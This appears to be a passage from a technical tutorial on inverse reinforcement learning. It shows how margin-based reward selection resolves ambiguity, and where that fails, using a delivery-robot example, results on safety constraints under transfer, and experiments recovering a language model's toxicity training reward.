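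Suppose the delivery robot must choose between route F, with feature expectations (3, 1), and route G, with (2, 2.1). The table applies the tests to three weight vectors from earlier sections, all of which make E the best route on the first square. The ordinary margin criterion gives (4, 5), the incenter is (1, 1), and maximum margin planning gives (5, 4) with losses of 1 for A and 4 for B. The operator's true weights are either (2, 1) or (1, 2), the two edges of the wedge. The regrets use the true weights scaled to length 1.

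| True weights | Learned weights | Angle | Regret on the first square | Regret on F or G | Order of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 5) | 24.8° | 0 | 0.40 | tied |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 18.4° | 0 | 0.40 | right |
| (2, 1) | (5, 4) | 12.1° | 0 | 0 | right |
| (1, 2) | (4, 5) | 12.1° | 0 | 0 | tied |
| (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 18.4° | 0 | 0 | wrong |
| (1, 2) | (5, 4) | 24.8° | 0 | 0.54 | wrong |

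On the first square, the operator loses no reward whichever weights are learned. In the new choice between F and G, (4, 5) and (1, 1) pick G, while (5, 4) picks F. An operator with weights (2, 1) prefers F by 7 to 6.1, and one with (1, 2) prefers G by 6.2 to 5. The tests can also give different results for the same learned weights. If the operator's true weights are (2, 1), the incenter ranks A and B correctly but picks the wrong new route.

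The angle between raw weight vectors can be misleading, because different weights may rank every policy identically. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, adding the same number to all five position weights changes the angle but not how the weights rank policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a family of distances called STARC that avoids this problem. The calculation replaces each reward with a standard version, which removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. It then divides each standard version by its size and measures the distance between the two results. Skalse and Abate prove that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so in the environment where the designer computes it, regret is sure to be low if and only if the distance is small.

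### Why the margin adds no evidence

Suppose one operator has weights (0.8, 0.6) and another has (0.6, 0.8). Both take route E on the first square, although they would disagree about F and G. Each weight vector gives the demonstration a probability of 1, so by Bayes' rule the demonstration should not change the learner's odds between the two. The second vector has twice the margin, 0.80 against 0.40, but the learner calculated those margins from the list of routes and the weights, so they add no evidence about the operator.

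If the demonstrator is optimal, the same reasoning applies to every pair of vectors inside the consistent set. (On the edges, where E ties with another route, the probability can be lower because an operator might have taken the other route.) A margin method therefore chooses within the set by adding an assumption about the reward. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists margins and priors as ways to resolve the ambiguity.

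Skalse and Abate prove that no selection rule can always identify the intended reward when two rewards would produce the same data. They describe a rule as a function that takes the data and returns one reward that fits, so it must return the same answer in both cases. If the two rewards call for different decisions, that answer is wrong for at least one of them. A rule that picks a reward near the middle of the set of rewards that fit, such as the circumcenter, can at most halve the worst error.

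How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the designer will use the reward. Skalse and Abate show that a demonstrator who reveals every optimal action gives the learner enough information to act optimally in the same environment. Except in a trivial case with one state and two actions, that information isn't enough to recover the ranking of all policies. If the demonstrator shows only one of several equally good actions, the data don't even determine which policies are optimal. For example, the weights (2, 1) fit a demonstration of E but give A the same score, while under the true weights (1, 2) A scores 9 and E scores 12. A positive margin prevents this error.

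The formal results are much worse for new environments. Suppose an action leads to a quiet street or a busy one with equal probability. A reward of 0 for both streets has the same average as a reward of 10 for the quiet street and −10 for the busy one, so we can't tell them apart from behavior in this environment. If roadworks then make the action always lead to the busy street, the first reward gives 0 and the second gives −10. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward that fits the old behavior perfectly can take any average value wherever the transition probabilities change. Skalse and Abate find a similar problem when only the discount factor changes, even slightly.

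These theorems allow the reward to depend in any way on the next state, so they don't apply in full to rewards that are weighted sums of a few known features. That restriction is itself an assumption, though often a reasonable one. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives limits on regret in a new environment, but it assumes a normalization under which each observed policy corresponds to exactly one reward.

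### When a large margin would be evidence

The assumption behind a margin method is sometimes true. People may choose clear-cut examples when teaching, or step in only when they care strongly about the outcome. Suppose the operator normally lets the robot choose its own route and takes control only when the best route wins by at least 0.8, under true weights of length 1. The learner can then infer from the demonstration of E that both gaps are at least 0.8. This narrows the possible range of w₂/w₁ from between 0.5 and 2 to between 1.09 and 1.33, and every value in the narrower range favors G over F.

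Here the extra information comes from the operator's rule for choosing when to demonstrate, which a designer can ask about or check in the records. Without such a rule, using the margin criterion amounts to assuming that the operator demonstrates only when the gaps are as large as the geometry allows.

Repeated behavior can also favor a large margin if the operator makes worse mistakes less often. In the model from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the operator picks each route with probability proportional to e^(α × value). If α is 5, twenty runs on E in a row have a probability of 0.61 under (0.6, 0.8) and 0.08 under (0.8, 0.6), which favors the larger margin by nearly eight to one. If the operator is less reliable, with α = 1, the same twenty runs slightly favor (0.8, 0.6). Under those weights, E's narrow lead over A makes mistakes toward A more likely, but its wide lead over B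 makes mistakes toward B unlikely enough to compensate. Even in this model, the weights with the larger margin are not always the more probable ones.

A skilled teacher may choose close calls rather than clear-cut examples, because close calls reveal the most about a trade-off by showing where the demonstrator's preference changes. These examples have small gaps under the true weights.

Real preferences also include many near-ties. If the operator's true weights are (2, 1), A and E tie, and a rule that maximizes the margin will reject these weights, just as a required gap of 1 ruled out the true reward in Ng and Russell's grid. Having many alternatives makes this more likely. In a city with thousands of routes, some route is usually almost as good as the best, so the smallest gap under the true weights is probably tiny.

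Treating near-ties as errors can make this worse. *Learning from Failures*, which applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models, identifies comparisons with small or negative gaps and requires a larger margin on them. It proves that this shrinks the set of acceptable weights, and concludes that the reward becomes less ambiguous. But if the weights can be any length, the learner can meet the larger margin by scaling them up, so the requirement rules out no direction inside the set and removes no ambiguity about decisions.

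If the length of the weight vector is fixed, the requirement rules out some directions, possibly including the right one. Suppose the operator's true weights are (0.8, 0.6), so that E beats A by only 0.4. Requiring a gap of 0.8 over A excludes these weights, and the nearest direction that meets the requirement is almost 11 degrees away. *Learning from Failures* acknowledges that its method for finding errors may mistake ambiguity in the preferences for error.

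### Safety limits under transfer

Experiments on new tasks show that a learned reward can fail for reasons that have little to do with how the learner chose it. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, simulated demonstrators who pursued different goals but obeyed the same safety limits. They tried three ways of turning the demonstrations into a reward for new tasks:

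- learning a separate reward from each demonstrator and averaging them;
- learning one shared penalty together with a separate reward for each demonstrator;
- learning only the shared penalty, with the demonstrators' goals already known.

Lindner and colleagues ran their main tests on 10 × 10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. They used 100 random seeds in each of three conditions. The task stayed the same in the first condition and had new goals in the second. In the third, the agent learned in an environment where 20% of its moves were random and then acted in one where none were. None of the three approaches produced safe policies in any condition. These runs used maximum entropy, and they report qualitatively similar results with a maximum-margin method.

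They also prove that in some tasks with limits, no reward can guarantee safe behavior. Suppose a rule lets the delivery robot take route A on at most half of its runs. An operator who cares only about time would then take A on half the runs and E, the next fastest, on the other half. A reward can make this mixture optimal only if A and E tie, and then taking A on every run, which breaks the rule, is also optimal. No weights can give the mixture a positive margin either, because A and E can't both be worse than their average. Both selection methods fail here because they assume that a reward alone can express what the operator is doing.

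Lindner and colleagues also used a driving simulator, with five seeds. In one test, the learner saw only left and right turns and then had to drive straight through the intersection. In another, it learned among defensive drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. Cars trained on the learned rewards usually avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other vehicles. Violations became much more frequent when Lindner and colleagues combined the learned penalty with a new goal, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. Margin methods can have the same problem, as in the earlier cycle lane example.

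Their own method treats any mixture of the demonstrated policies as safe and finds the best mixture for the new goal, without choosing a reward to explain the demonstrations. The resulting policies were safe in all of these tests, but good performance on the driving task required about 200 demonstrations. When the search found no safe policy, the car stopped before the intersection.

### Recovering a language model's training reward

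Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can train a model on a known reward and then try to recover that reward from the model's answers. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this with two small models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, which they had trained to write less toxic text. Each trained model served as the demonstrator, and its original version supplied the alternatives. The learned reward was a weighted sum of the original model's internal features.

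Joselowitz and colleagues call their method maximum-margin, but their loss adds up the gaps and counts negative ones double. That sum is closer to the soft version of Ng and Russell's linear program than to maximizing the smallest gap.

In a toy version with 500 short sentences, each ending in a toxic or harmless adjective, the learned reward separated the two groups well, with a separation score of 0.97. Its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40. Assuming no ties, this means it ordered about 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward can therefore separate good answers from bad ones and still rank individual answers poorly.

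In the main experiment, the recovered rewards classified toxic text with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. Both did slightly better than the reward that Joselowitz and colleagues had used in training. That improvement is useful for a toxicity classifier, but it is weak evidence that the method recovered the training reward, because a perfect copy would have matched the original's accuracy and made the same mistakes.

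*Learning from Failures* measured the distance to the training reward as well as classification. It used 20,000 pairs of answers, one from the original model and one from the model trained to be less toxic. The table gives the results for a 410-million-parameter model. F1 measures classification by combining precision and recall, and a lower STARC distance means a closer match to the training reward. The "small gaps" versions require more of comparisons in which the learned reward scores the two answers closely or in the wrong order. The "wrong labels" versions do the same for answers that the learned reward misclassifies, judged by known toxicity labels.

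| Method | F1 | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, wrong labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, wrong labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, small gaps | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, small gaps | 0.802 | 0.822 |

Requiring a larger margin on close comparisons improved classification but moved the learned reward further from the one used in training. For the maximum-margin method, the distance rose by 24%. The figures in *Learning from Failures* contradict its conclusion that this small-gaps approach recovers the reward most faithfully. One likely reason for the increase is that many pairs contained two harmless answers. The training reward would score these almost equally, but the larger margin forces the learned reward to score them further apart.

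The versions that came closer to the training reward had access to toxicity labels, which are new information about what the reward should be. This fits the argument that new evidence, rather than a stricter margin, improves the match. However, these versions also applied stricter requirements to the answers they flagged, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. It also covers only one model and one task.

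The failure-aware rewards were still useful for training. When *Learning from Failures* used them to train a language model, about 6% of the model's answers were toxic, compared with 9% for rewards from the standard methods and 4% for the original training reward. A designer who only wants less toxic text might reasonably prefer the failure-aware rewards, but the STARC distance matters more for auditing what a model has learned to pursue.

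There seem to be no direct tests yet of whether larger margins go with smaller reward errors. Outside the margin literature, *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a method can fit the observed behavior well without recovering an accurate reward. It compares two methods whose estimates of each action's long-term value have the same error, 0.083, but whose reward errors are 18.62 and 4.76. Both methods measure rewards relative to a "no treatment" action, so an error in that action's value affects the reward of every other action in the same state. One method's error in that value was about four times the other's.

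### Demonstrations that narrow the set

Watching the same person in different situations can give more evidence. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person with one lasting reward, such as one for being courteous to other drivers. Each task adds its own known reward, such as one for parking successfully, and the person acts optimally for the sum of the two.

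If the learner can design the tasks, it can find the lasting reward by binary search. In each state, the person chooses between staying and moving to a reference state with a reward of zero. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying and observes the choice. Each choice halves the range of possible rewards for that state, and one demonstration covers all the states, so the number of demonstrations grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to bring the error below 0.01.

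The delivery robot's designer could do something similar. The first square leaves w₂/w₁ between 0.5 and 2, a range whose midpoint is 1.25. The designer could therefore offer the operator a choice between a route that saves 5 more units of time and one that keeps 4 more units of distance from pedestrians. If the operator takes the second, the ratio must be at least 1.25, which shrinks the wedge from 37 degrees to 12. Every direction left in the wedge favors G over F.

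This extra demonstration also lowers the largest possible margin from 0.94 to 0.55, as close comparisons usually do. A large margin may mean only that the learner has seen few close comparisons.

Usually the learner can't design its tasks. Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even one chosen to cause trouble. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains all the weights it still considers possible, and it acts on the weights at the center. If its choice falls short by more than ε, the person demonstrates the right one. The demonstration rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner fits a smaller one around the rest. With d features and weights between −1 and 1, their proof limits the number of mistakes to

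2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε).

With two features and ε = 0.1, the bound is 48 mistakes over any number of tasks. They also show that in the worst case every algorithm must make a number of mistakes that grows with d · log(1/ε).

The learner in this setting also needs a rule for choosing one weight vector, and the one it chooses, the center of the ellipsoid, is no more likely to be the true one than many other points. The guarantee holds because the person corrects the learner whenever its choice leads to a serious mistake, so the person must notice such mistakes and always demonstrate the best behavior. Even then, the learner may never find the true weights. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more. If a feature never varies, no demonstration can reveal its weight, and a margin method would set that weight to zero.

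Demonstrators with different habits can also help, even if none of them is optimal. Kim and colleagues assume a known limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. They prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards, and they give a condition that guarantees the set shrinks. Suppose earlier demonstrators have covered 50 state–action pairs, a new one spends 10% of the time on other pairs, and the rewards add up to 1. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's limit is below 0.1/50 = 0.002. This condition is strict, but it is sufficient rather than necessary, so less skilled demonstrators may also help.

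The kind of comparison matters as well as the number. In *Learning from Failures*, the learned rewards came closer to the training reward as more of the pairs contrasted a toxic answer with a harmless one. Joselowitz and colleagues found that adding harmless answers to a fixed set of toxic ones made the ranking worse.

### Checking which decisions depend on the method

A designer who can't collect more demonstrations can still find out which decisions depend on the selection rule. They list decisions the robot will face, then learn the weights several times with different losses, such as an equal loss for every alternative and one that grows with distance from the demonstrated path. They also vary the norm, the units and the list of alternatives. If a decision changes between runs, the demonstrations don't determine it.

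Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because margin methods all tend to choose weights away from the edges of the consistent set. In the delivery robot example, changing the norm has no effect, but that stability isn't evidence of what the operator wants.

For linear rewards, the designer can check all the weights that fit the demonstrations instead of only a few. For each pair of options, a linear program finds the largest lead in reward that one option can have over the other under any consistent weights, with each weight between −1 and 1. A second program does the same for the other option. If one lead is zero, that option never has the higher reward under consistent weights. If both are positive, the demonstrations don't determine which option has the higher reward. The table applies both checks to three choices.

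| Options | Under (4, 5) | Under (1, 1) | Under (5, 4) | Largest lead of the left option | Largest lead of the right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) or (2, 4) | right | right | right | 0 | 2.5 |
| (3, 1) or (2, 2.1) | right | right | left | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| (4, 0) or (1, 5) | right | right | right | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The robot can safely take (2, 4) over (3, 1), because every nonzero weight vector in the consistent set scores it higher. In the middle row, the choice between F and G depends on the loss. In the last row, all three learned weight vectors score (1, 5) highest, but an operator with weights (2, 1) would choose (4, 0), a disagreement that comparing only the learned weights would not reveal.

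If the demonstrations are inconsistent, there may be no nonzero weights that satisfy every comparison. The designer can then allow a total violation just above the smallest achievable one and run the same programs. If a decision remains open, the most useful next step is to ask the operator to demonstrate that exact choice. One demonstration on F and G would settle that choice, whatever the margin on the first square.
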